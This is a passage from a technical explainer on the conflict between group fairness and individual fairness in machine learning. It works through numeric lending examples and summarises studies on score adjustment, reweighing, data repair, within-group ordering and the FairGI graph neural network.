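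The simplest version of this remedy sets the similarity of every cross-group pair to zero in the joint objective. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* applies the same idea to graph models by comparing people only within their own group. However, this removes a safeguard against reaching parity by picking unsuitable members of one group. Dwork and colleagues' matching step makes that harder because it takes account of who resembles whom across groups. Without the cross-group similarities, the engineer has to rely on the prediction loss to discourage poor choices.

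### The smallest adjustment that brings parity

In *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) start from a trained model's scores and look for the adjustment that gives both groups the same score distribution with the least average squared change. They rule out constant scores, which satisfy both aims but are useless.

The best adjustment maps each group's scores onto a common distribution. With two groups, it replaces both groups' scores at each percentile with their average, weighted by group size. The order of people within each group stays the same.

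Suppose the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in A, and a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in B. The common distribution has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The new scores are

A: 0.55 + 1.5 × (score − 0.60)

B: 0.55 + 0.75 × (score − 0.50).

| Original score | New score in A | New score in B |
|---|---|---|
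| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 0.850 | 0.775 |

The adjustment raises group B's average, but an applicant with an original score of 0.8 does better in group A. Applicants from the two groups with the same original score get equal treatment only when that score is 0.7.

The adjustment also changes differences within each group, stretching those in A by a factor of 1.5 and shrinking those in B to 0.75 of their size. A Laplacian penalty squares these differences, so its within-group part is multiplied by 2.25 for A and by about 0.56 for B. If the two groups had equal individual disparity before, A's is now four times B's, and the individual-fairness ratio rises from 1 to 4. Two applicants in A whose scores were already as far apart as the Lipschitz condition allows now exceed the limit by 50%. Dropping the comparison across groups therefore doesn't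 remove the conflict when the spreads differ. If the spreads were equal, the adjustment would only shift one group's scores up and the other's down, leaving differences within each group unchanged.

### How much parity a looser rule allows

Xu and Strohmer prove that this adjustment never satisfies the Lipschitz condition across groups, for any L, unless the original scores already had parity. Two applicants with the same original score are at distance zero, so the condition requires them to get the same new score. But at some original scores, applicants from different groups get different new scores. Partial parity, in which everyone moves only part of the way to the new score, fails for the same reason. Adding random noise that averages zero doesn't help, since the expected scores still differ.

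The proof relies on both groups' adjustments applying to every possible score. The separated groups in the earlier example had no scores in common, so this assumption did not hold and the two aims did not conflict.

For the general case, Xu and Strohmer turn to a looser rule with two thresholds, ε and δ. People whose original scores are within ε of each other must get new scores within δ. The adjustment meets this rule if

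largest change to anyone's score ≤ (δ − ε) / 2.

Two people who start at most ε apart can each move by at most the largest change, so they end at most ε plus twice that change apart. If the allowance is too small for full parity, everyone can still safely move this fraction of the way:

(δ − ε) / (2 × largest change).

In the example with unequal spreads, nearly all of group A scores between 0.3 and 0.9. The largest change in that range is 0.20, for an applicant in A who drops from 0.3 to 0.1. A lender that sets ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.25 can safely move everyone halfway, which narrows the gap in averages from 0.10 to 0.05. This answer is cautious because the formula allows for two applicants with the same original score to end 0.40 apart, whereas applicants in this range would end at most 0.30 apart even after the full adjustment.

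A single extreme applicant can decide the result, because the formula uses the largest change. If scores are exactly normally distributed with unequal spreads, the adjustment keeps growing towards the tails and there is no largest change, so the guarantee needs bounded scores. The allowance can also be large in practice. Xu and Strohmer fitted a linear regression to predict the grades of 20,454 law students and estimated the largest change at 0.959. To guarantee full parity between white and non-white students, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.9 in the units of the model's output. They calculated such guarantees on two datasets but did not measure how differently the adjusted models treated actual pairs of similar people.

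### Whether parity must treat equals differently

Benítez-Peña and colleagues also start with the case of adjusting a fixed model's scores, and their argument is much the same. They conclude that parity "necessarily introduces individual-level inconsistencies" whenever the groups' scores differ, and extend the point to other stages of learning and to partial parity.

The conclusion holds for the least-change adjustment, as Xu and Strohmer prove, but not for every adjustment. A constant score is the obvious exception, though there are more useful ones. In the example with unequal spreads, a score of 0.7 is one standard deviation above the mean in both groups. A single cutoff at 0.7 therefore approves about 16% of each group, so the decisions satisfy statistical parity, and applicants with equal scores get the same decision. This works at only one approval rate and requires a hard cutoff.

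Retraining offers more ways to meet both aims because the model can change which inputs it relies on. Suppose a lender's score is the average of an income rating and a postcode rating. Incomes have the same distribution in both groups, but members of A tend to live in postcodes with higher ratings. Two applicants from different groups both have an income rating of 0.6, with postcode ratings of 0.8 and 0.4, so they score 0.7 and 0.5. If the lender retrains the model on income alone, both can score 0.6. This removes both the group gap and the difference between two people with the same income, but the lender loses any information about repayment that the postcode provided.

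A group penalty can lead the model to rely less on the postcode, since doing so reduces the penalty. Whether this also reduces individual disparity depends on the similarity measure, and here it does if people with similar incomes count as similar. Relying less on the postcode is less effective at reducing the group gap if incomes differ between the groups, because a model based on income alone would still have a gap.

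### An experiment with group distance

Wu and colleagues describe a test on the Adult income data in which moving the groups closer together reduced individual fairness more when the groups had started further apart. In the original study, a University of Southampton research report titled *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness* (Zhou, 2022), the comparison of different group distances used simulated people. Zhou used Adult only to vary how strongly the method changed the data.

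Disparate-impact removal changes numerical feature values so that their distributions in the two groups move closer together. A repair level from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the change. On the Adult dataset, Zhou deleted sex, repaired five other features, including age and weekly working hours, and trained a logistic regression at each repair level. The gap in favourable predictions between men and women reached zero at a level of about 0.6. Over the same range, predictions gradually became less consistent with those of their nearest neighbours. With race in place of sex, the trends were similar but less steady.

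Zhou simulated datasets of 20,000 people with five features. Across each set of 30 datasets, Zhou increased the difference between the groups in either the mean or the variance of one feature. The table gives approximate results for a normally distributed feature and a skewed one.

| Difference between the groups | Distance at which repair began to lower consistency | Consistency before and after repair, at distance 0.2 |
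|---|---|---|
| Mean, normal feature | 0.125 | 0.98, 0.94 |
| Variance, normal feature | 0.225 | 0.953, 0.963 |
| Mean, skewed feature | 0.16 | 0.95, 0.93 |
| Variance, skewed feature | 0.24 | 0.92, 0.95 |

At the same distance, repair lowered consistency when the groups' means differed and raised it when their variances differed. One likely reason is that groups with the same mean need little adjustment near the centre, where most of the similar people from different groups are, while a difference in means requires moving everyone. When Zhou varied two features at once across 1,000 datasets, repair raised consistency in every dataset where only the variances differed.

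These distances are poor thresholds for a real project. Zhou calculated the distance between racial groups in Adult at about 0.11, below every value in the table's middle column, but consistency tended to fall as the repair level rose. An engineer also can't use these distances in Dwork and colleagues' limit on the gap, because Zhou used a sliced distance, which projects the features onto many single lines and combines the distances along them. A sliced distance takes less computation than the full earth mover's distance, but it is never larger and can be much smaller, so it could make the limit look tighter than it is.

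Another of Zhou's experiments suggests that the last steps towards parity reduce consistency the most. Reweighing adjusts the influence of training examples so that group membership and outcome are independent in the weighted data. Zhou applied it at different strengths to 1,000 simulated datasets. Reducing the strength from full to 0.9 raised consistency in 942 of them, while reducing it from 0.1 to zero did so in only 486. Both reductions widened the group gap in more than 970 datasets. On this evidence, a lender could partly narrow its gap with little effect on consistency. But repair and reweighing both change the data, and a group penalty in the training loss may have a different effect.

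### Why the groups differ

Binns argues that the conflict often comes from inconsistent assumptions about why the groups differ. In one example, a college panel believes that adversity lowers group A's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The panel could act on this belief through a group measure such as statistical parity, or through its similarity measure, by treating an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to one from B with 1600. If it believed that the difference came from personal choices, it would have no such reason to adjust the scores. The measures conflict when the panel demands parity, which assumes that the gap is unjust, but compares individuals by raw score, which assumes that a score means the same in both groups.

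If the two groups' SAT scores have the same shape and their averages are 100 points apart, adding 100 points to A's scores reduces the earth mover's distance between the groups to zero. The Lipschitz condition then guarantees parity. If the averages are 150 points apart, a distance of 50 points remains, and the condition still permits a gap in outcomes. If the spreads differ, no fixed number of points will align the groups, and the panel would have to compare people by their rank within each group. Dwork and colleagues had suggested a general version of this, which looks for a new distance that brings the groups near each other while staying as close as possible to the original one.

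*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* also questions the division between the two kinds of fairness. It connects Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition to base rate tracking, a group criterion that compares differences in groups' average scores with differences in their actual outcomes. It argues that group criteria are at least as good as individual ones at diagnosing bias.

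Neither argument gives the engineer the numbers to put into the similarity matrix. Binns acknowledges that it is unclear how decision-makers are supposed to obtain a similarity measure. Justifying the 100 points would require evidence about how much adversity lowers scores, and people can reasonably disagree about that evidence. An average also fits individuals badly, because an applicant from A whose parents paid for test preparation gets the same 100 points as one who studied between shifts. And if the panel chooses the adjustment because it closes the gap, the earth mover's distance will be near zero whatever caused the gap. The engineer should therefore settle on the similarity measure, and record the reasons for it, before calculating the distance.

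An adjusted measure also causes a problem for a lender that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions. Suppose a model sees only a credit score, and the similarity measure treats 600 in group A as equal to 650 in group B. The individual penalty then pulls the model's output at 600 towards its output at 650. Other pairs of applicants pull its output at 650 towards its output at 700, and so on up the scale. Because the model cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to, it can lower this part of the penalty only by making its output depend less on the credit score. A model with other inputs can also use those that reveal the group.

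## How a group penalty moves individual disparity

A model can close the gap between groups by shifting one group's scores up or the other's down, or by compressing everyone's scores towards one value. Shifting pushes apart the scores of equally qualified people from different groups. Compression keeps those scores together, but it also brings the scores of strong and weak applicants closer. Both reduce the group penalty, so the other terms in the loss and the model's inputs determine which one happens.

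### Four applicants

Suppose group A has two applicants with qualifications of 6 and 8 out of 10, and group B has two with 4 and 6. The target score is a tenth of the qualification. A model that hits every target gives A an average score of 0.7 and B an average of 0.5, so the gap between the groups is 0.2. The two applicants with a qualification of 6 both get a score of 0.6.

The model can make two adjustments. It can lower both scores in A by t and raise both scores in B by t. It can also pull scores towards 0.6, which lowers the score of 0.8 by u, raises the score of 0.4 by u and leaves the scores of 0.6 unchanged.

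| Applicant | Target | Score after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| A, qualification 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 − t |
| A, qualification 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − t − u |
| B, qualification 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + t + u |
| B, qualification 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + t |

Two applicants miss their targets by t and two by t + u. The gap in averages is 0.2 − u − 2t, and the equally qualified pair differ by 2t. If only that pair counts as similar, the total loss is

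[t² + (u + t)²]/2 + λG(0.2 − u − 2t)² + λI(2t)².

To find the minimum, write v for u + t, the full change to the 8 and the 4, and g for the remaining gap, 0.2 − t − v. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and v to zero gives

v = 2λG × g and t = 2λG × g / (1 + 8λI).

Putting both back into the definition of g gives the gap itself:

g = 0.2 / [1 + 2λG + 2λG/(1 + 8λI)].

| λG | λI | Group gap | Difference between the two 6s | Mean squared error |
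|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.0064 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.0150 |

When λI is zero, t equals v, so u is zero and the model only shifts each group as a whole. It does this because squared error is larger for one big change than for two changes half its size. Fully closing the gap by moving all four scores by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error, while moving only the 8 and the 4 by 0.2 adds 0.02. The shift preserves the difference of 0.2 within each group, so an individual penalty that compared people only within their own group would not change, even though the two 6s are now 0.16 or more apart.

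Raising λI to 1 cuts the difference between the 6s by about four-fifths and makes the model rely mostly on compression. At λG = 1, the scores become 0.586 and 0.676 in A, and 0.524 and 0.614 in B. The gap widens a little. The squared error rises by 22% at λG = 1 and by 58% at λG = 10.

The accuracy losses from the two penalties are not additive here. With λG at zero, the individual penalty doesn't reduce accuracy at any weight, because the perfect model already gives both 6s the same score. It reduces accuracy only once the group penalty pushes their scores apart.

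### Who ends up with the same score

*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) proves that every perfectly group-fair model implicitly matches people in one group with people in the other, and that two such models can match people differently.

Suppose each matched pair of applicants gets the average of their two targets, which is the most accurate score they can share. A complete shift matches the four applicants by rank, so the 8 in A and the 6 in B both score 0.7, and the 6 in A and the 4 in B both score 0.5. Complete compression matches the two 6s with each other and the 8 with the 4, so all four applicants score 0.6. Both methods reduce the gap between groups to zero, but complete compression has twice the squared error of a complete shift.

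An individual penalty on cross-group pairs thus favours some matches over others. *Fairness Through Matching* makes this choice explicit. The engineer specifies a matching, then trains the model to give matched people similar predictions. A lender might find a matching easier to defend than a value of λI, since it can inspect the pairs.

### Models that cannot see the group

Now remove group membership from the inputs, and suppose qualification is the only input left. The two 6s must get the same score, so t is zero and only compression remains. The loss becomes

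u²/2 + λG(0.2 − u)²,

which is smallest when the gap is 0.2/(1 + 2λG). At λG = 1 the gap is 0.067 and the squared error 0.0089. At λG = 10 they are 0.010 and 0.0181. A model that does see the group approaches the same results as λI grows without limit, because that also forces t to zero.

The group penalty now reduces individual disparity even though λI is zero. If scores are interpolated linearly between the four qualification values, the scores of applicants with a 6 and a 6.5 originally differ by 0.05. At λG = 1 they differ by 0.017, about a third as much, and the Laplacian penalty for that pair falls to about a ninth of its original value. Studies can therefore disagree about the direction of the effect, because the same group penalty widens score gaps between equally qualified people when the model can identify their groups, but narrows gaps between similarly qualified people when it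 can't.

The improvement is partly misleading because the model now gives very different applicants almost the same score. At λG = 10, the applicant with an 8 scores 0.61 and the one with a 4 scores 0.59, and individual penalties of the usual form don't discourage this. The ranking also hasn't changed, so a lender with money for one loan would still pick the applicant with the 8.

Complete parity disturbs the ranking. If f(x) is the score for qualification x, equal averages require f(6) + f(8) = f(4) + f(6), so f(8) must equal f(4). The score therefore can't rise both from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 8, so in at least one group the two members end up tied or in reverse order.

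Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a general version for group-blind models, which don't take group membership as an input. If the features never determine a person's group with certainty, and the most accurate predictions don't satisfy demographic parity, then no group-blind model that satisfies parity keeps the original order within both groups. A model that uses group membership can satisfy parity and keep the order within each group, as Xu and Strohmer's adjustment does.

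Divol and Gaucher also show that the best group-blind model with parity bases each person's prediction on the one it would have made without the parity requirement and on how much more common the person's features are in one group than in the other. The second quantity amounts to an estimate of the person's group. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep their original prediction, as the 6s do here.

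### Guessing the group from other features

Real applicants have many features, some of which reveal their group. A group-blind model can use these features to approximate a group-dependent shift.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed how a group penalty can increase individual disparity, using 2,000 simulated job candidates. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. Past employers had hired on experience alone. The researchers trained a classifier on experience and hair length, using Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint to equalise hiring rates. The classifier nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience and short hair lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience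 gained them. If candidates with similar experience count as similar, individual disparity went up, even though sex was not an input to the model.

Lipton and colleagues studied records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme and found the same pattern as in the contrived hair-length example. The original decisions showed almost no gender gap, so they simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, applying the constraint to the held-out half of the data turned 43 acceptances into rejections, 5 of them for women. Most of the students whose decisions changed were close to the cutoff, and those whose other features suggested they were male tended to lose out.

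Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cutoffs for each group are the most accurate way to reach any given pair of approval rates. On a dataset about which employees leave a company, separate cutoffs reached parity at the same accuracy as the group-blind method, which raised the ratio between the groups' rates from 65% to 69%. But separate cutoffs require the decision-maker to use group membership openly, which is often illegal.

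An engineer who has to leave group membership out of the model's inputs could therefore try to predict it from the remaining ones before setting λG. If the prediction is close to perfect, the trained model can shift the groups almost as if membership were an input. If it is no better than chance, there will be little gap to close. For predictions between these extremes, the likely result is a mixture of compression and uneven shifts, which help people who resemble the lower-scoring group whether or not they belong to it.

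### When equals start out unequal

The four applicants were initially treated equally when they had equal qualifications, so a shift could only make the pair's treatment less equal. Suppose instead that past decisions favoured group A, and the targets are 0.05 too high for everyone in A and 0.05 too low for everyone in B. A model that matches these targets has a group gap of 0.3 and gives the two applicants with a 6 scores of 0.65 and 0.55.

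If group membership is an input to the model and λI is zero, the gap is 0.3/(1 + 4λG). At λG = 0.125, A's scores fall by 0.05 and B's rise by 0.05, so the gap falls to 0.2 and both 6s score 0.60. At λG = 1, the gap is 0.06, but the 6 in A scores 0.53 and the 6 in B scores 0.67. As λG increases, the difference between the two 6s shrinks from 0.10 to zero, then grows to 0.14 with B higher.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that varying the two weights often reveals ranges in which group and individual fairness improve together. Undoing a bias of this sort can produce that joint improvement, which ends once the shift exceeds the bias. Zhou's reweighing experiments fit this explanation, since the last steps towards parity reduced consistency the most. Comparing an unpenalised model only with a heavily penalised one would miss the range in which both measures improve.

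### Uneven benefits

The effect looks different again if individual disparity means unequal benefit. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, by Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, sets a person's benefit to the decision minus the true outcome plus 1. Approval and repayment each count as 1, refusal and default as 0. An applicant whose decision matches their outcome has a benefit of 1. Someone who gets a loan and defaults has 2, and someone who would have repaid but gets no loan has 0. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and average benefit μ, the inequality index is

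(1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The index is zero when all benefits are equal. Its between-group part is the value it would take if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' own indices, each multiplied by the group's share of the population and by the squared ratio of its average benefit to μ.

Suppose groups A and B each have one applicant who would repay and one who would default. The lender decides both cases in group A correctly, so each applicant there has a benefit of 1. The table shows three ways of treating group B.

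| Decisions in B | Benefits in B | Approval gap | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0, 1 | 50 points | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Approve only the one who would default | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Approve only the one who would repay | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the approval gap is zero in both of the last two rows, although total inequality rises by half in one and falls to zero in the other. The prediction loss is lower in the row with no inequality, but only if the features let the model distinguish the two applicants.

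Speicher and colleagues prove a related result about two models that meet the same accuracy requirement, one chosen to minimise total inequality and the other to minimise only the between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second model has more inequality both within groups and in total. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The first model's total can't be higher than the second's, so if its between-group part is larger, its within-group part must be smaller. However, the theorem compares two optimal models, so it doesn't establish that adding a group penalty to an ordinary model raises total inequality. In the last row of the table, closing the gap lowers it.

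Speicher and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 5,786 COMPAS defendants, where the favourable prediction is that a defendant won't reoffend. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues that equalises false negative rates, here the shares of white and non-white defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend, and tightened its limit on covariance in 20 steps. As between-group inequality fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality rose only as the permitted covariance went from 80% to 60% of its original level. The effect on the total was modest, since it stayed roughly between 0.16 and 0.175 throughout.

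This is partly because the between-group part was tiny to begin with, at most about 0.004 in this experiment. Its share of the total grew when the researchers split defendants into finer groups by sex, race and age together. Unlike a plain gap between two groups' rates, the between-group part also depends on group size. In one of the researchers' examples, 70% of the people who deserve an unfavourable decision belong to one group and 30% to the other. False positive rates of 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller give a between-group part of 0.06. Swapping the two rates leaves the gap at 0.2 but lowers the between-group part to 0.04.

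Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in *Stairway to Fairness*, which tested recommendations from four language models released in 2024. They used the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, to measure inequality in recommendation quality on a film dataset with 620 test users. For the model with the most accurate recommendations, the index was 0.13 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.71 between individual users. They compared finished systems and didn't train with a group penalty. Still, with so much inequality inside the groups, a penalty could equalise the group averages while barely changing the quality of recommendations most users receive.

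If benefit is the score minus the target plus 1, the four applicants with unbiased targets have an average benefit of 1 in every row of their table, and the index equals half their mean squared error. A pure shift at λG = 1 gives both people in A a benefit of 0.92 and both in B a benefit of 1.08, so narrowing the gap in scores opens a gap in benefits that is entirely between groups. Adding the individual penalty brings the 6s together but raises the index from 0.0032 to 0.0039. Using the index means treating the targets as what people deserve, so it is a poor guide when the group penalty is meant to correct biased targets.

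### Order and distance within a group

*A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (Lazri, Brugere et al., 2023) uses another definition, which treats the scores of a model trained only for accuracy as the fairest available comparison between members of the same group. In its example, two women, Alice and Barbara, have scores of 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, have 0.75 and 0.50. Lowering Carl's score to 0.25 gives both groups the same scores, but Carl now ranks below Dan despite a stronger application. Lowering each man's score by 0.25 also makes the groups' scores equal and keeps Carl ahead of Dan.

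Their measure covers every pair of people in the same group. If sᵢ and sⱼ are two members' original scores and s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ their new ones, the pair counts as a violation when

|(s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ) − (sᵢ − sⱼ)| > ε,

where ε is a tolerance. The result is the share of within-group pairs in violation, which Lazri and colleagues average over tolerances from 0 to 0.5.

This measure and a similarity-based one can give opposite results. A group-dependent shift has no violations under this measure, because everyone in a group moves by the same amount, but it can separate similar people in different groups. In the example, Alice and Dan both started at 0.50, and the recommended adjustment leaves Dan at 0.25. Compression does create violations, even though it brings similar people's scores closer together without reversing their order. When the four applicants' scores all become 0.6, the difference within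 each group changes by 0.2, which is a violation at any tolerance below 0.2. An engineer who reads that a group penalty "harms within-group fairness" needs to know whether the penalty reordered people or only shrank the differences between their scores.

Lazri and colleagues varied the weight of the group penalty on three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and a survey of law students used to predict who passes the bar exam). They tested one penalty that compares the groups' full score distributions using an earth mover's distance, and another that compares only their means and variances. For each weight, they trained logistic regressions, small neural networks and support vector machines five times, without the protected attribute as an input. In every combination, a smaller group gap came with more within-group violations. COMPAS had the largest increases and the least stable results. Their explanation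 is that the seven COMPAS features don't distinguish the racial groups well enough, so the model has to distort its scores heavily to equalise them across groups.

The table shows their logistic regressions with the earth mover's penalty. The drop in AUC, which measures ranking quality, gives a sense of the size of the effect. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. The group gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, averaged over all cutoffs.

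| Dataset | Gap, no penalty | Gap, with penalty | AUC, no penalty | AUC, with penalty | AUC, proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.186 | 0.007 | 0.901 | 0.847 | 0.860 |
| COMPAS | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.740 | 0.588 | 0.718 |
| Law students | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.869 | 0.712 | 0.818 |

Compression alone would keep everyone in the same order and leave AUC unchanged, so the change in AUC means that at least some people changed places. This reordering is visible on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 56.9%, but accuracy barely reflects it on the law data. The penalised models there predicted that every student would pass the bar exam, and because 88.9% of the test students did, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

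### Transforming the data instead

The remedy in the last column changes the applicants' features and leaves the accurate model unchanged. Lazri and colleagues first train that model and match each group's scores to the score distribution of the whole population, percentile by percentile. They then pair each training example with the person in the population whose score is closest to the matched score. For a new applicant, the method finds the ten most similar training examples in the applicant's own group and averages the features of the people paired with them, giving closer examples more weight. The original model scores this average. Because the matching preserves order, people should mostly keep their rank within the group.

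The method made group gaps about as small as the penalties did and kept AUC higher on all three datasets. The advantage was clearest on COMPAS, where accuracy fell only to 67.1%. On Adult, the earth mover's penalty was slightly more accurate than the method at the usual cutoff of 0.5.

This comparison isn't quite even, because the method needs to know each new applicant's group to choose a transformation. Lazri and colleagues suggest that a compliance team could transform the data before giving it to modellers, who would never see the protected attribute. But two applicants with identical features and different groups would still get different transformed features and usually different scores. This is still a group-dependent shift, applied one step earlier, and a law against using the group in lending decisions would probably not permit it.

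Lazri and colleagues also list some technical limits. The method assumes that people with similar scores have similar features. If they don't, averaging the counterparts' features can produce a combination unlike any real person's. The system also has to store the whole training set. The method offers only one level of group fairness, with no weight to adjust, so a lender that wants to halve its gap can't use it without modifying it.

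Penalties may be able to do better than this comparison suggests, since neither of the two tested here did anything to preserve order within groups. In *Within-group fairness*, Kim, Yu and Kim (2023) developed training methods that control fairness between and within groups together. They report better within-group fairness with no loss of accuracy or between-group fairness.

In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) change the group penalty itself. They compute a risk for each group from its members' prediction errors, then minimise the average risk plus a penalty on differences between the groups' risks. The risk can give extra weight to errors above the group's average, which discourages the model from doing well for a group on average but badly for a few of its members. They report that the approach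 yields individual fairness within each group and compares well with other fairness methods. Because the penalty is based on errors, a lender that needs equal approval rates couldn't rely on it.

### When a new order is justified

All of this assumes that the original order within each group is worth preserving. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) examines when it is. In its example, women and men with the same education are equally capable, but a model trained on biased pay data gives every woman 90% of the score of a man with the same education. The order among women is still correct, so a cutoff of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women removes the bias completely, and reordering the women would only add errors. The paper proves that separate cutoffs can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased scores rank people correctly within each group. Reordering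 makes sense only if the data also misrank people inside a group, for instance if employers underpaid mothers more than other women.

The effect on individual disparity also depends on the group criterion. With statistical parity, the most accurate decisions approve everyone above a cutoff specific to their group. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that this isn't always true for criteria that compare outcomes among approved or among refused applicants. Suppose approved applicants repay more often in group A than in group B, and the lender must equalise the two rates. The lender can lower A's rate by approving a few people in A who will probably default, ahead of others in A who would probably repay.

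Goethals and colleagues also measured how much common methods reorder individuals, using neural networks on five datasets. With an adversary penalty, between 3% and 16% of the pairs within a group swapped places, depending on the dataset and ignoring ties. COMPAS had the fewest swaps within groups, but about 10% of all its pairs changed order, a pattern that a group-dependent shift would produce. COMPAS ranked at the opposite end in Lazri and colleagues' results, possibly because they withheld race from the model, while the theory in *Reranking individuals* assumes that the model takes group membership as an input.

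The most extreme case was the Meta Fair Classifier, a method that takes a fairness measure as input and optimises a classifier for it. On the law data it came close to reversing the original order, swapping about 94% of the pairs among non-white students and 87% among white students. On Adult, Zemel and colleagues' method of learning fair representations produced an order within each sex that was almost unrelated to the original. The model gave a favourable prediction to only 0.5% of people, although 24% actually had high incomes. That rate suggests that most of its scores were nearly identical, in which case tiny differences would have determined the order. Goethals and colleagues used default settings for every method, so better settings might have avoided these results. Retraining a neural network with no fairness penalty would also reorder some people, so the penalty may not be responsible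 for every swap.

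## Graph models with a demographic group penalty

When people in a graph link mostly to their own group, averaging over those links can widen the difference in decisions between groups while making linked people more alike.

Suppose group A has two applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and group B has two with 0.7 and 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.6, the lender approves one person in each group. Linking the two people in each group and replacing their scores with the average gives both applicants in A 0.65 and both in B 0.55, so the lender approves everyone in A and nobody in B. This reduces a Laplacian penalty that counts only linked people as similar to zero and leaves the gap in average scores at 0.10, but it raises the approval gap from zero to 100 percentage points.

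Real networks also have links between groups, which draw the groups' averages together. But averaging over contacts' scores can reduce the spread within each group by a larger proportion. Suppose each person has ten contacts, eight of them from their own group, and the contacts' scores are otherwise unrelated. Averaging then reduces the gap between the groups' averages to 60% (0.8 − 0.2) and the spread within each group to about 32% (1/√10), so the two groups' scores overlap less than before.

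Kariotakis and Konar prove an upper bound on the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The bound grows with the distance between the groups' average representations and with the spread inside each group. The spread matters because the last step of the network is non-linear, so two groups with the same average representation can still have different average probabilities. A smaller spread lowers the bound, but the bound doesn't cover decisions made with a hard cutoff. In the lending example, the smaller spread opened the approval gap.

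FairProp removes the distance between the groups' average representations. After each round of averaging over links, it shifts each person's representation, instead of their score, by the difference between the overall average and their group's average. On Pokec-n, a Slovak social network in which the groups are regions, this cut the parity gap from 6.6 points to 0.2, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.3%.

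### How FairGI works

*Bridging the Fairness Divide* introduced FairGI, which trains a graph neural network with both a group penalty and an individual penalty. When some group labels are missing, a separate graph network trained on the people with known labels estimates the missing ones. On Pokec-n, which has 66,569 people, FairGI used 200 known labels.

The main model is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each contact. Its group penalty has two adversarial terms and two covariance terms, all based on each person's estimated group, which the adversary is trained to predict. One adversarial term covers everyone and is meant to promote statistical parity, while the other covers people with a positive true outcome and is meant to promote equal opportunity. The covariance terms cover the same two sets of people, one each, and are meant to steady the adversarial training,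 which tends to be unstable. The parity terms come from FairGNN, an earlier method by Dai and Wang that has no individual penalty.

The paper proves that a perfect solution to the adversarial problem gives equal opportunity between the true groups, even though training uses estimated ones. The proof assumes that, among people with a positive outcome in the same true group, the estimated group label is unrelated to the representation. This assumption seems doubtful because the estimator and the main model use the same features and links.

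The individual penalty compares people only within their own group. For group p it is

L_p = Σ (similarity of i and j) × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / n_p,

where zᵢ is the model's output for person i and n_p is the number of pairs in the group with non-zero similarity. The original aim was to minimise the larger of the two groups' values. FairGI relaxes this to a cap on each group's value and then moves the cap into the loss:

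individual penalty = Σ L_p + Σ λ_p × (L_p − cap).

The engineer fixes each λ_p and the cap in advance, so λ_p × cap is a constant and has no effect on gradient descent. The rest is a weighted sum that multiplies each group's value by 1 + λ_p. On Pokec-n the two multipliers were 1.5 and 2.25 throughout training, regardless of which group had the higher disparity.

The full objective is

total loss = prediction loss + β × adversarial terms + η × covariance terms + α × individual penalty,

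so α plays the part of λI, and β and η share the part of λG. The paper used very different weights on its three datasets.

| | Pokec-n | NBA | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (individual penalty) | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.5 |
| β (adversarial terms) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| η (covariance terms) | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Known group labels | 200 | 50 | 500 |

FairGI leaves pairs from different groups out of its individual penalty to avoid the conflict with parity that Dwork and colleagues described. A group-dependent shift therefore doesn't increase that penalty. The group terms don't prevent such a shift either, as long as the representations and scores have the same overall distribution in both groups.

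### FairGI's results on three networks

The task on Pokec-n is to predict a person's field of work. NBA has 403 basketball players, grouped by nationality, and the task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median. Credit has 30,000 bank clients, grouped by age, and the task is to predict default. The researchers used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

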